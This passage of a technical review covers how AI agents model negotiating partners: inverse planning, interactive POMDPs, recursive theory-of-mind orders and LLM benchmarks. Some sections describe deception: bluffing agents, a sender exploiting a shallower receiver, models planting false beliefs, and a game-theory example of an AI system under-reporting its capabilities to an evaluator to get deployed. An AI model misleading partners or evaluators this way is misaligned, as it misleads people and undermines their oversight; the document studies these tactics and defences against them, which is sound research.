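Language models now do much of the modeling that once required an expert. In *AutoToM* (2025), a language model proposes a small set of possible beliefs and goals and estimates the probabilities that link them to actions, and a separate module then computes the posterior. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) uses a separate model call to estimate how likely an action is under each hypothesis. These estimates are a weak point because their errors multiply across actions. If the model estimated a patient seller's chance of conceding at 0.6 instead of 0.3, two concessions would raise the probability that the seller wants a quick sale to only 0.64, not 0.88.

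*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) uses a language model to write short programs that could have produced the partner's behaviour. Each program predicts one action at every step. The method gives that action probability 1 − *ε* and divides the small remainder *ε* among the others, so an occasional wrong prediction doesn't rule out a good program. This approach suits partners that follow a routine, where searching for deeper goals may be wasted effort.

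In *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) use both a partner's offers and its messages to estimate its priorities. Each hypothesis is a set of weights for how much the partner cares about each issue. A language model reduces a message to a signal such as "delivery matters". The probability of that signal under a hypothesis is delivery's share of the total weight. If that share is 0.6 under one hypothesis and 0.3 under another, the message doubles the odds in favour of the first. The system multiplies the signal's probability by the probability of the partner's latest offer, which it calculates by assuming that partners gradually lower their demands.

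In one test, six GPT-4.1 agents negotiated over a sports facility, where only 3 of 720 possible deals were acceptable to everyone. When every agent inferred the others' preferences from both offers and messages, all six agreed in 62% of 500 negotiations, compared with 56% when they learned from offers alone and 37% with no explicit model of those preferences. Most of the gain came from Bayesian tracking of the offers, and messages added a little. When only the lead negotiator modelled the others, messages made almost no difference (46% against 45%). Agents that asked the language model to estimate the others' preferences reached full agreement only 32% of the time.

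Other systems represent how an opponent decides as well as what it prefers. In *SOM* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a language model builds a graph of the opponent's decision process. The graph starts with direct links from everything the agent can observe to the opponent's action. After each round, the model proposes possible intermediate factors, such as a belief that the other players will bid low. The system merges proposals that mean the same thing, counts how often each recurs and discards the rarest. To predict the next action, it works through the graph one link at a time, guided by examples of reasoning that led to correct predictions about that opponent.

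Their main test was a game in which each player picks a number from 1 to 100 and the closest to 80% of the average wins. Against opponents that reasoned step by step, GPT-4o alone won 4% of games. It won 19% with direct links from observations to actions, 51% with intermediate steps, and 61% with the full system. Its prediction error fell from 43% to 25%. Llama 3 8B, a weaker model, won 31% of games with a graph that GPT-4o had built, compared with 7% using its own step-by-step reasoning. Cao and colleagues caution that the links are dependencies inferred from observation, not verified causes of the opponent's choices. GPT-4o is also an old model, and stronger ones may need less help.

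An agent also has to use what it infers about its partner. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could identify a partner's preferences correctly without reliably gaining from that knowledge.

### When several goals explain the same behaviour

Baker and colleagues begin with the example of a woman who walks down the street, stops, turns and runs back the way she came. She may be behaving erratically, may have changed her mind, or may have posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand. Each explanation corresponds to a different version of their model, and an observer can't tell from the action alone which one is right.

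Part of this ambiguity would remain however many choices the planning agent observed, because the softmax rule contains *β* and *Q* only as a product. A partner that cared twice as much but chose half as consistently would behave the same way. The planning agent can still learn how much the supplier values speed relative to money, but only from choices that trade one against the other.

An agent's behavior is also ambiguous because it depends on what the agent believes. The selling agent may have lowered its price because it wrongly believes that the manufacturer has a cheaper offer, not because the supplier needs cash. The basic model of Baker and colleagues can't represent false beliefs, since it assumes that the partner sees the whole situation. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (Pitliya, Catal et al., 2025) describes an agent that keeps its own beliefs separate from those it attributes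 to its partner. In a very small test on a three-by-three grid, two agents without this ability collided while trying to swap corners, while an agent with it went around the other. But allowing for separate beliefs adds possible explanations, so the observer needs more evidence to choose among them.

The best remedy is to create a situation in which the candidate goals lead to different actions. Suppose the planning agent offers payment today in return for 5% off, and estimates that a seller in a hurry would accept with probability 0.9 and a patient one with probability 0.1. Starting from even odds, one answer moves the probability that the seller wants a quick sale to 0.9 or 0.1, further than two ordinary concessions would. Albrecht and Stone describe methods that weigh the value of such information against the drawbacks of seeking it. They also warn that a probe can change the partner's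 behaviour. In this case, the selling agent would learn that the manufacturer has cash ready and is keen to sign. If the drawbacks are too great, the planning agent should keep both goals in its calculations and prefer offers that work reasonably well under either.

### When the true type is missing

Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with one another, so it can't show that all of them are wrong. Suppose the selling agent's concessions depend on the supplier's stock levels, and it concedes in 20 of 40 rounds across several contracts. With the same two candidates as before, the planning agent would become 99.6% sure that the supplier is holding out for a high price. But a seller of that type would concede in about 12 rounds on average, and would have less than a 1% chance of conceding in 20 or more.

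That last calculation is a hypothesis test, the standard way to detect the problem. The planning agent checks whether the type it considers most likely could plausibly have produced the record, however badly the other types explain it. If that type fails repeatedly, the agent can switch to a cautious strategy, such as making an offer that would be acceptable whatever the seller wants. The test doesn't show why the type failed or what should replace it.

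To find a replacement, the agent needs a way to generate new candidates. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) uses observations to generate possible goals, then weighs them with Bayesian inverse planning. In one example, someone puts the letter block "i" on top of "n", and the method generates "pink" as a word the person may be spelling. Similarly, if the record of concessions includes stock levels, a language model could use it to generate the hypothesis that concessions follow stock levels. The agent may not need to find the exact type. Albrecht and Stone cite experiments in a simple pursuit game where agents did well with partners outside their set of types, as long as the set contained similar ones.

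### When the partner changes

Old evidence can also make an agent slow to notice that another agent's goal has changed. Suppose the selling agent concedes ten times, and then the supplier receives a large order and stops needing cash. The planning agent would have to see eight refusals in a row before it judged holding out to be the more likely goal.

The usual remedy is a model that allows the goal to change. If the planning agent assumes a 10% chance that the goal switches between rounds, two refusals are enough. However, the agent can then never be very sure, since even an endless run of concessions would leave the probability that the goal is a quick sale at about 0.94. In the first maze experiment, a model that allowed the goal to change matched people's judgments better than models with a fixed goal. But a fixed switching rate works only if the new goal is already among the candidates.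 Albrecht and Stone list changing behaviour among the field's open problems.

Fictitious play with a little added randomness gives an agent some protection even without a correct model of how the other agent changes. Liu and colleagues prove that, in simple games, the agent's average result approaches that of the best single strategy in hindsight, whatever the other agent does. But even the best single strategy may do poorly against an agent that keeps changing.

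### When the partner acts to mislead

Most plan recognition methods assume that the partner doesn't know anyone is watching. A partner that does know can choose its actions to lead the observer to a particular conclusion. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) presents a method for choosing an animated character's actions so that a viewer who reasons by inverse planning will reach the intended conclusion, for example that one character is helping another. A selling agent could use the same method to deceive. If the supplier is desperate for cash, its agent can refuse twice, which lowers the planning agent's probability of a quick sale from 0.5 to under 0.08 and delays the supplier only briefly.

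The planning agent can add a bluffing supplier to its candidates. Suppose it splits the 0.5 probability that the supplier wants a quick sale into 0.4 for a supplier that shows its hurry and 0.1 for one that imitates a patient seller. After two refusals, the total probability that the supplier wants a quick sale is 0.21, so the bluff has worked less well. The planning agent still can't distinguish a bluffing seller from a patient one while they act alike. It has to wait until refusing would hurt a bluffing supplier, such as when the supplier's own payment is due.

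Messages deserve even less weight than refusals, since an agent gives up nothing by sending them. Konishi and colleagues assume that partners are broadly truthful, but suggest that future work could add a reliability score to give less weight to messages that don't fit the partner's offers. In Zhang and colleagues' test, by contrast, some simulated counterparts send messages that reveal little about their stance, and the agent isn't told which kind it faces.

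None of this protects an agent from a deception it hasn't thought of. The best general safeguard is to limit how much it can lose if its model is wrong. Albrecht and Stone describe methods in which the agent considers every model within a chosen distance of its best estimate and picks the action with the best worst-case result. At distance zero it trusts its estimate completely, and at the maximum it treats the partner as a perfect adversary. The planning agent might choose a small distance for a routine order of packaging and a large one for a five-year contract, even with the same evidence about the selling agent.

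## How far should an agent reason about what the other thinks?

A selling agent that refuses two offers to look patient is reasoning about what the planning agent will conclude. The planning agent may suspect this, and the selling agent may expect it to. Each further step of this reasoning takes more computing, and taking too many steps can do as much harm as taking too few.

### Two agents at a one-lane door

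Suppose two delivery robots reach opposite sides of a door wide enough for only one. Each must decide at the same moment whether to go or wait. The order of an agent's theory of mind is the number of levels of "I think that you think" in its reasoning. An order-0 agent ignores what its partner thinks and goes. An order-1 agent assumes that its partner is order 0, expects it to go, and waits. An order-2 agent assumes that its partner is order 1, expects it to wait, and goes.

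| | Order 0 (goes) | Order 1 (waits) | Order 2 (goes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Order 0 (goes)** | Collide | Pass | Collide |
| **Order 1 (waits)** | Pass | Deadlock | Pass |
| **Order 2 (goes)** | Collide | Pass | Collide |

Two order-1 agents deadlock because each waits, expecting the other to go. Raising both to order 2 doesn't help, because they then collide, just as two order-0 agents do. An order-2 agent also does worse than an order-1 agent when its partner is order 0. An order-3 agent would wait and so get past an order-0 partner, but only by luck, because it would be wrong about why its partner was going.

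Game theorists would usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. The door problem has two obvious equilibria: the first robot goes and the second waits, or the reverse. Neither robot can tell from this which of them should wait. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) gives this as one reason to have an agent predict what its partner will do and choose the best response instead. The other is that an equilibrium doesn't specify what an agent should do if its partner departs from it.

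### Interactive POMDPs

Their method extends the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a standard planning model for a single agent that can't see everything. A POMDP lists the possible states of the world, the agent's actions and their effects, what the agent may observe, and its rewards. The agent keeps a probability for each state and picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

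In a well-known example, a contestant faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. The prize is worth 10 and the tiger −100. Listening subtracts 1 from the contestant's total and correctly identifies the tiger's side 85% of the time. After one growl from the left, opening the right-hand door is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 on average, so the contestant should listen again. After two growls from the left, the probability that the tiger is there is about 0.97, and opening the right-hand door is worth about 6.7 on average.

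Suppose there is a second contestant, and the tiger moves to a random side whenever either of them opens a door. If the other contestant opened a door between the two growls, the first growl no longer indicates where the tiger is, and the probability is back to 0.85. An ordinary POMDP can represent the other contestant only as noise, with a fixed chance of opening a door on each turn. But a contestant who has heard only one growl has good reason not to open a door. An agent that models the other contestant's beliefs can account for this when deciding whether to rely on both growls.

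An interactive POMDP does this by putting models of the other agent into the state. If *S* is the set of physical states and *Mⱼ* is the set of possible models of agent *j*, agent *i* keeps probabilities over

*ISᵢ* = *S* × *Mⱼ*,

which contains every combination of a physical state and a model of *j*. Some models are simple, such as one in which *j* acts at random or with fixed frequencies. Others give *j* its own beliefs and rewards and assume that it acts rationally on them. Since *j*'s beliefs may include models of *i*, the beliefs are nested.

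After each observation, agent *i* uses every model of *j* to predict what *j* did, what *j* would have observed, and how *j*'s beliefs would have changed. It then updates the probability of each combination by Bayes' rule. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that neither agent can see or directly alter the other's beliefs, so *i* can influence *j*'s beliefs only through what *j* observes.

Programs can't compute exact solutions for endlessly nested beliefs, so they stop at a finite level. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the world and about level-0 models, and so on. The program first solves each level-0 model as an ordinary POMDP, which gives the probabilities of that agent's actions. Given these probabilities, each level-1 problem is also an ordinary POMDP, and its solution gives the action probabilities needed to solve level 2.

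The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of levels because each model at one level has its own set of models at the level below. With *M* models per level and *l* levels, the program must solve on the order of *Mˡ* POMDPs. Ten models per level means about 1,000 POMDPs at level 3 and 100,000 at level 5. Solving POMDPs is PSPACE-hard even with a limited planning horizon, so it is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem, and no algorithm can solve every case with an unlimited horizon. Planning further ahead also multiplies the situations a plan must cover. In the two-player tiger game, a player can hear six combinations of growls and door creaks on each turn, which makes about 60 million possible sequences over ten turns.

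*Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) reduces the computation needed to track beliefs by keeping a random sample of possible states and beliefs at each level instead of all of them. It doesn't reduce the number of plans to compare.

Even with more computing power, an agent that reasons to any finite level may fail to predict a partner that reasons more deeply. To model every possible partner, it would have to model one that was completely modelling it in return. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this self-reference to the halting problem, the classic example of a problem that no program can solve in every case.

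### When agents disagree about the game itself

Two agents may also have different ideas of what game they are playing. In *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025) argue that interactive POMDPs don't cover this, and extend multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs) to do so. A MAID represents a game as a network of chance events, decisions and payoffs, with arrows showing what affects what and what each agent sees before it decides. In a standard MAID, every agent knows the diagram, knows that the others know it, and so on. The extended version contains several diagrams, each with the probabilities that every agent assigns to the various diagrams.

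In their example, an AI system has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low capabilities otherwise. It reports its capabilities as high or low, and a human decides whether to deploy it. The human can see the true capabilities and is testing whether the system is honest. Deploying an honest system is worth 1 to the human, deploying a dishonest one −5, and deploying nothing 0. The system gets 1 if the human deploys it and −1 if not. However, it wrongly believes that the human can't see its capabilities and wants to screen out powerful systems. A highly capable system therefore reports low capabilities, expecting the human to deploy it, but the human sees that the report is false and doesn't.

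Game theorists usually handle differences in belief by assuming a common prior, meaning that everyone started with the same probabilities and then received different information. A common prior is impossible here because it would have to give the real game a probability of zero, as the system does in every case, yet the human is certain of the real game.

Foxabbott and colleagues prove that games of this kind still have Nash equilibria under standard conditions, but they consider these equilibria poor predictions. In one, the human acts at random in the game that the system imagines, which the system has no reason to expect. Their alternative starts at the deepest belief and works upwards, much as one solves an interactive POMDP. Suppose the system thinks that the human expects an honest report. It then predicts that the human will deploy it only if it reports low capabilities, so it always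 reports low capabilities. The real human foresees this and deploys the system only when the report is true.

The paper supports the method with proofs and this one example, not with tests on working agents. It also describes a mistake that the planning agent could make or provoke. If the selling agent mistook questions about stock levels for an audit, its evasive answers would reveal little about the price the supplier wants.

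### When extra depth pays

*Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022) measures how much it helps to reason more deeply about what others think, using simulations of Colored Trails, a board game about trading. Players need chips of certain colours to reach their goal squares. Two bidders simultaneously make one offer each to a third player, the responder, who accepts the offer that is better for it, or neither. Everyone can see everyone's goal, but not how deeply the others reason.

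An order-0 bidder knows only how often the responder has accepted each offer before. In one example, two offers would each gain the bidder 70 points, but the responder would lose 10 points from one and gain 55 from the other. The order-0 bidder sees no difference between them and picks one at random. An order-1 rival predicts this. If the rival gives the responder 55 points and keeps 75, it will tie half the time and lose half of those ties, so its expected gain is 0.75 × 75 = 56.25 points. It does better by giving 60 and keeping 70, which is sure to win. An order-2 bidder in the first bidder's place expects the offer of 60 and matches it for a 50% chance of gaining 65 points, since outbidding the rival would gain it only 5.

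In each run, the bidders played 1,000 practice games and then one that counted, and the researchers averaged the results of 5,000 runs. When the board stayed the same and the rival was order 0, an order-0 bidder gained 14.8 points and an order-1 bidder gained 16.8. When the board, chips and goals changed every game, the order-0 bidder gained nothing and the order-1 bidder gained 22.0. Orders 2 and 3 brought further, smaller gains against rivals that also used theory of mind, but order 4 added no significant gain.

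The gap between 0 and 22 probably exaggerates how much order 1 would help a language-model agent. The order-0 bidder treated every new board as completely unfamiliar, and there are 5²⁵ boards. It kept predicting that the responder would accept anything, so it asked for all the chips. Most language models would avoid this mistake without any practice. Still, the experiment supports the idea that reasoning about goals helps most when an agent can't rely on past experience.

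Each agent can also gain from reasoning more deeply, even though the two do worse when both do it. On the unchanging board, two order-2 bidders gained 14.4 points each, slightly less than two order-0 bidders. The responder's gain rose from 21.4 to 28.1 because the order-2 bidders competed more effectively for its chips.

The deeper bidders in this experiment could also act at a lower order whenever that predicted their rival better. De Weerd and colleagues point out that the best reply to a rival of order *k* − 1 is to reason at order *k*, and that a bidder which overestimates its rival may do worse. A sensible agent would therefore aim to reason one order above its partner, so it needs to estimate the partner's order. De Weerd and colleagues cite estimates that people average only 0.5 to 1.5 steps.

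### Estimating the partner's order

*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way for language-model agents to make this estimate. It calls two agents' orders "aligned" when they differ by exactly one. An order-0 agent is therefore aligned with an order-1 agent, but two order-1 agents are misaligned.

Mu and colleagues' adaptive agent simulates partners of order 0, 1 and 2, and gets a predicted action from each. It picks one of these predictions based on which orders have been right so far, and chooses its own action to fit. They tried two rules for picking. Follow-the-Leader uses the order with the fewest errors. Hedge starts every order with a weight of 1, multiplies the weight by about 0.37 after each error, and picks an order at random in proportion to the weights. If the partner at the one-lane door goes, the weight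 of order 1 falls to 0.37 and the other two stay at 1. The chance that the agent will predict "go" next time rises from 0.67 to 0.84. The agent can't yet distinguish order 0 from order 2, but this doesn't affect its prediction here because both go.

The agents ran on Llama 3.3 70B, an old model by late 2026, and worked in pairs on four tasks without communicating. In the first, a repeated matrix game, each agent chose A or B in 15 rounds, and both scored 5 points whenever their choices differed. In one version they remembered only the partner's last choice, and in another they had a count of all its choices. In the second and third tasks, the agents had to reach separate goals on a small grid without blocking each other. In the third, one agent had to back away from its goal to let the other through. In the fourth, Overcooked, they cooked and delivered onion soup in a cramped kitchen. The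 table gives average points for the matrix game, where more is better, and average steps for the others, where fewer is better. Where the table gives a range, it covers several pairings.

| Task | Misaligned fixed orders | Aligned fixed orders | Adaptive agent with fixed-order partner | Two adaptive agents, Follow-the-Leader | Two adaptive agents, Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix game, last choice (maximum 75) | 0 | 75 | 70–75 | 0 | 68 |
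| Matrix game, all choices (maximum 75) | 0–22 | 75 | 70–75 | 0 | 64 |
| Navigation 1 (limit 30) | 23–30 | 6 | 6–8 | 21 | 8 |
| Navigation 2 (limit 30) | 30 | 7–8 | 7–11 | 27 | 9 |
| Overcooked (limit 100) | 84–100 | 44–51 | 44–58 | 51 | 51 |

The adaptive agent did almost as well with each fixed-order partner as an agent of the ideal order would have. But two adaptive agents that used Follow-the-Leader scored nothing in the matrix game. They probably revised their estimates in the same way at the same time, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping to the same side. Hedge chooses randomly, so one agent can change its estimate while the other doesn't.

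The effect of mismatched orders is strongest in these tasks. The matrix game has only one right reply to each choice, and Mu and colleagues started it from a failed round so that agents couldn't succeed by luck. When they added a third option and made the model's output more random, misaligned pairs scored 35 to 66 points. Aligned pairs scored 47 to 74, with orders 1 and 2 scoring lowest. Since the researchers made both changes at once, it's unclear which mattered more.

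The agents also had no way to agree on a convention. With a rule such as letting the robot with the lower serial number go first, they could solve the problem at the door without any theory of mind. Estimating a partner's order is most useful when the agents have no such rule and can't send a message.

### How a deeper reasoner exploits a shallower one

Mismatched orders merely waste time when agents share a goal, but they are more dangerous when interests conflict. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) simulates a buyer whose choices reveal its preferences to a seller. Buyers that reasoned deeply enough made misleading choices, for instance by feigning interest in an item they didn't want so the seller would charge less for the one they did. Suspicious sellers learned to reinterpret the buyers' choices or ignore them.

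*Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) shows step by step how such a trick works in a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share, in multiples of a tenth. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. The paper numbers its levels from −1, so each level's number is one lower than the corresponding order used here.

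An order-1 receiver considers three types of sender. One makes random offers, and the other two want to keep as much as possible but differ in how much they can be pushed to offer. Against either greedy type, the receiver rejects low offers until the sender raises them. Rejecting a random sender's offers achieves nothing, so the receiver does best to accept every offer.

An order-2 sender can simulate all this. It opens with a generous offer, which a greedy order-0 sender would almost never make, so the receiver concludes that it is facing a random sender. The order-2 sender then cuts its offers sharply. A random sender is equally likely to make any sequence of offers, so the low offers don't change the receiver's mind. On average, the sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected, depending on the sender's preferences.

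The receiver can defend itself by reasoning more deeply as well, but if it always assumes a cunning partner, it makes the opposite mistake, called over-mentalising. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) models agents that see trickery in a straightforward partner and lose out because of it. *Theory-of-Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* (Alon, 2026) describes the result as paranoid-like. If the supplier really needs cash and its agent lowers the price, an over-mentalising planning agent might mistake the concession for bait, refuse it, and lose a good contract.

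### Noticing what the model can't explain

The 2024 work on the ultimatum game proposes a defence in which the receiver keeps its shallow model but checks whether that model can account for what is happening. The method, called the ℵ-IPOMDP (read "aleph-IPOMDP"), adds two tests to an interactive POMDP.

The first test checks whether the sender's behaviour is typical of any known type. The receiver simulates many sequences of offers from each type and compresses them with gzip, a file-compression program. Repetitive sequences compress more than varied ones, so a long run of identical low offers would be too orderly for a random sender. The second test compares the receiver's total winnings with what it would expect from each type. A random sender offers 0.5 on average, so a receiver that accepts everything should collect about 6 units over 12 rounds. Its total would fall below 3 in fewer than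 one game in a hundred.

Like the hypothesis test for a missing type, these tests can reject every candidate type. Once a type fails either test, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game. If no types remain, the receiver stops trying to predict the sender and refuses every later offer. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the receiver would switch to minimax instead.

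Refusing everything also hurts the receiver, so the method works mainly as a threat. The deeper sender can simulate the receiver, including its tests, and predicts that taking too much will end the game. In the simulations, the sender still posed as a random sender, but it had to vary its offers and pay out more. With one group of settings, the ratio of the sender's winnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

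The threat only deters a sender that knows about it, but a sender that knows the tests exactly can stay just within their limits. Strict settings also made the receiver break off games with senders that really were random. Some settings cut its winnings against a deceptive sender by more than half compared with having no tests, and no settings were best against every sender. The tests can't distinguish a trick from an error in the receiver's model, such as wrong assumptions about how often each type occurs.

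A planning agent that used these tests would therefore need a milder response than permanent refusal, such as pausing the negotiation and asking a person to look at the record. Alon, Barnby and colleagues suggest that an alarm could instead prompt the agent to reason one level deeper. The agent would then do the extra computing only when its simpler model had failed. But if its partner responded in the same way, each could keep reasoning deeper to outdo the other, which would use a lot of computing.

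## Do language models form accurate beliefs about other agents and act on them?

An interactive POMDP stores its beliefs about a partner as explicit probabilities, so a programmer can read them and check whether the agent's actions follow from them. A planning agent that runs on a language model usually doesn't store its beliefs this way. It reads the selling agent's messages and writes a reply, and anything it has inferred about the seller is somewhere in the numbers the model computes in between. Researchers have looked for these beliefs by asking models questions, setting tasks that require an agent to account for its partners' beliefs, and examining models' internal states. A model that does well on one of these measures often does badly on another.

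### Predicting a partner and responding to it

Most tests of theory of mind in language models are variants of the false-belief test, in which a boy named Maxi has his chocolate moved by his mother while he is out. The model reads the story as an outsider and predicts where Maxi will look for the chocolate, but it doesn't have to do anything about his mistaken belief.

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that most theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models are broken for this reason. Someone who can predict what another person will do normally uses the prediction when deciding how to act, so psychologists can get away with testing the prediction alone. With a language model, nobody can take that second step for granted. Riemer and colleagues therefore measure literal theory of mind by the error in an agent's predictions, and functional theory of mind by its regret,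 the payoff it misses by not responding as well as possible to the partner it actually has. Over *T* rounds, regret is

Σ (*r′ₜ* − *rₜ*),

where *rₜ* is the agent's payoff in round *t* and *r′ₜ* is what the best strategy against that partner would have earned.

One study compared how well language models predict a partner's moves with how well they act on those predictions. The models played rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, against a partner that made the same move in all 100 rounds. Regret is how far a player's average score falls below the best possible score, so random play, which averages zero, has a regret of 1 per round. Llama 2 70B predicted the partner's move correctly 96.8% of the time, yet its regret was 0.97 per round, hardly better than playing at random. A simple learning program that kept a table of moves and payoffs had a regret of 0.08. Even when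 the researchers told a newer model, Llama 3 70B, what the partner's next move would be, its regret was 0.24.

These models are old, and one reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, behaved differently. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had a regret of only 0.07, although it predicted the partner's move correctly only 64% of the time. So an agent can also respond well to a partner whose moves it often mispredicts when asked. The same model did much worse in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Its partner copied the model's previous move. The model predicted 89% of the partner's moves correctly, but its regret was 4.8 points per round, compared with 0.25 for the simple program.

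Choosing each move at random a third of the time is the Nash equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, and no opponent can exploit it, so game theorists might defend the random player. Riemer and colleagues accept that this is the right standard when every agent plays optimally. But an agent that keeps playing randomly against a partner that always plays rock gives up a guaranteed win. Riemer and colleagues also accept that literal theory of mind is enough when a person makes the decision. For example, a purchasing manager who only wants a forecast of the supplier's next offer, and will bargain herself, doesn't need a model that bargains well.

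### Household tasks with private information

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured both abilities on the same tasks. Two or more agents, usually three, share a simulated house. Each can enter only some of the rooms, has information that the others lack, and can send only a few messages. One agent might know which cabinet a bowl belongs in, while only another can reach that cabinet. The team acts successfully if every object ends up where it should. Afterwards, each agent answers questions about what the others know, such as what state another agent thinks the fridge is in.

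A coding agent generates the tasks, first writing each goal as a logical formula. *Kₐ*(*φ*) means that agent *a* knows the fact *φ*, and *Kₐ*(*K_b*(*φ*)) means that *a* knows that *b* knows it. Goals can nest three levels deep. Before accepting a task, the system runs it with everyone's private information shared, to make sure the agents can physically do it. Without this check, 51% of the generated tasks were impossible even with full information.

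The main measure is Pass^3, the share of tasks that a team completes in all three attempts. This is strict, because a team with an even chance of success on each independent attempt would pass only one task in eight. Juneja and colleagues chose it because they consider one success in three to be luck. On the harder half of the benchmark, all seven models tested scored 0% on Pass^3 for acting but averaged 45% on the belief questions.

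Those two figures aren't directly comparable, since 45% is an average over single attempts. The table gives that average for both abilities. Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2 didn't finish all their runs, and the missing attempts count as failures.

| Model | Standard tasks: acting | Standard tasks: belief questions | Hard tasks: acting | Hard tasks: belief questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
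| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |

On the hard tasks, the models averaged a success rate of about 5% for acting, so the gap is large on either measure. At that rate, a model would succeed in three independent attempts on only about one task in 8,000, so a Pass^3 of zero is almost inevitable.

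On the standard tasks, however, there is no general gap. The models averaged 19% on both measures, and the two Gemini models acted better than they answered. The difference probably has a lot to do with how the hard tasks were generated. The coding agent wrote new tasks after reading earlier ones as examples, and for the hard set, 90% of these examples were tasks that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet or DeepSeek V3.2 had failed to complete, compared with 80% for the standard set. Juneja and colleagues were thus selecting for failures to act rather than failures to answer questions. Their result shows that models can often say what a partner knows in situations where they can't use the knowledge, but not how common such situations are.

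The failures examined by hand do look like failures to use beliefs. Of the 40, 37 came from mishandling who knew what. In one, the only agent that knew which table to use sent its first message to a partner it couldn't reach, then sent irrelevant information to the partner it could reach.

None of the seven is a leading model as of December 2026, and Juneja and colleagues haven't published results for newer ones. They plan to keep creating tasks from the failures of each new generation of models, so models could improve and still score zero on a later set.

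### Giving others chosen beliefs

GPT-5, an older model than GPT-5.4, did far better on a different test of acting on beliefs about others. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of beliefs to produce in characters in a building. The models could move objects and send characters in and out of rooms, but couldn't talk to anyone. For example, a model could make Olivia wrongly believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen by bringing her in to see it there, sending her out, and then moving it to the lobby. Some goals concerned one character's belief about another's belief, and some combined two or three such aims.

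Of the 600 tasks, 440 required at least one false belief. GPT-5 completed 80% of these, Claude Sonnet 4.5 48%, Claude Opus 4.1 36% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 34%. Two older Claude Haiku models completed only one task between them. People did better than every model except GPT-5, although their lead over Sonnet 4.5 was not statistically clear. They had first passed two simple tasks of the same kind, which screened out anyone who couldn't use the interface.

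Slater and colleagues also turned every task into a story with questions about who believed what. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all the questions correctly for 84% of the false-belief stories, and Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 did so for 81%, far above their scores for acting. GPT-5 scored 77%, slightly below its score for acting. It completed 74 tasks whose questions it got wrong and failed 62 tasks whose questions it got right, so its answers were a poor guide to which tasks it could complete. Slater and colleagues don't know why GPT-5 differs from the others, but suggest that training models as agents may have made them better at tasks presented for them to act on.

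The two studies differ in what the agent has to find out. In the building, the model sees everything and causes every event, and the characters always obey, so it can deduce Olivia's belief from a record of which rooms she was in and when. In the simulated house, each agent has to estimate what partners in other rooms have seen, and has only a few messages to check with. This difference probably explains much of the gap in scores, though the models and tasks also differ.

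An agent that can arrange what others see can mislead them without making a false statement. For example, a selling agent might leave another customer's old purchase order in a shared folder so that the planning agent concludes it has competition. All the capable models tested, and people too, were better at creating true beliefs than false ones, which Slater and colleagues consider a good sign. But the difference was much smaller for GPT-5, the most capable model. The test also measured only ability, since the models had no reason to deceive anyone and no opportunity to decline.

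### Hide-and-seek against opponents with known beliefs

The planning agent has no record of what the selling agent has seen, so it has to infer the seller's beliefs from past behaviour and then use them. A poor result doesn't show which step failed. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) separated the steps with a game of hide-and-seek. In each round, both players simultaneously choose 0 or 1. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they differ, and the hider's scoring is the reverse. A match lasts 50 rounds, and each model played 20 matches in each pairing.

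The opponents were six computer programs. Three followed simple habits, such as repeating a move that had just won and switching after a loss. The other three were recursive reasoners of orders 0, 1 and 2, like those described in the previous section. Because the researchers knew the programs' rules, they could calculate in every round the probability the opponent assigned to each of the model's possible moves, and how likely the opponent was to choose 1.

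This let them score three things separately. The payoff is the model's total over a match, from −50 to 50. The prediction score is the mean squared difference between the model's forecast and the true probability that the opponent would choose 1. The belief score is the same measure applied to the model's estimate of what the opponent expected the model to do. Always answering 0.5 requires no understanding, so the error it produces is the baseline for both scores.

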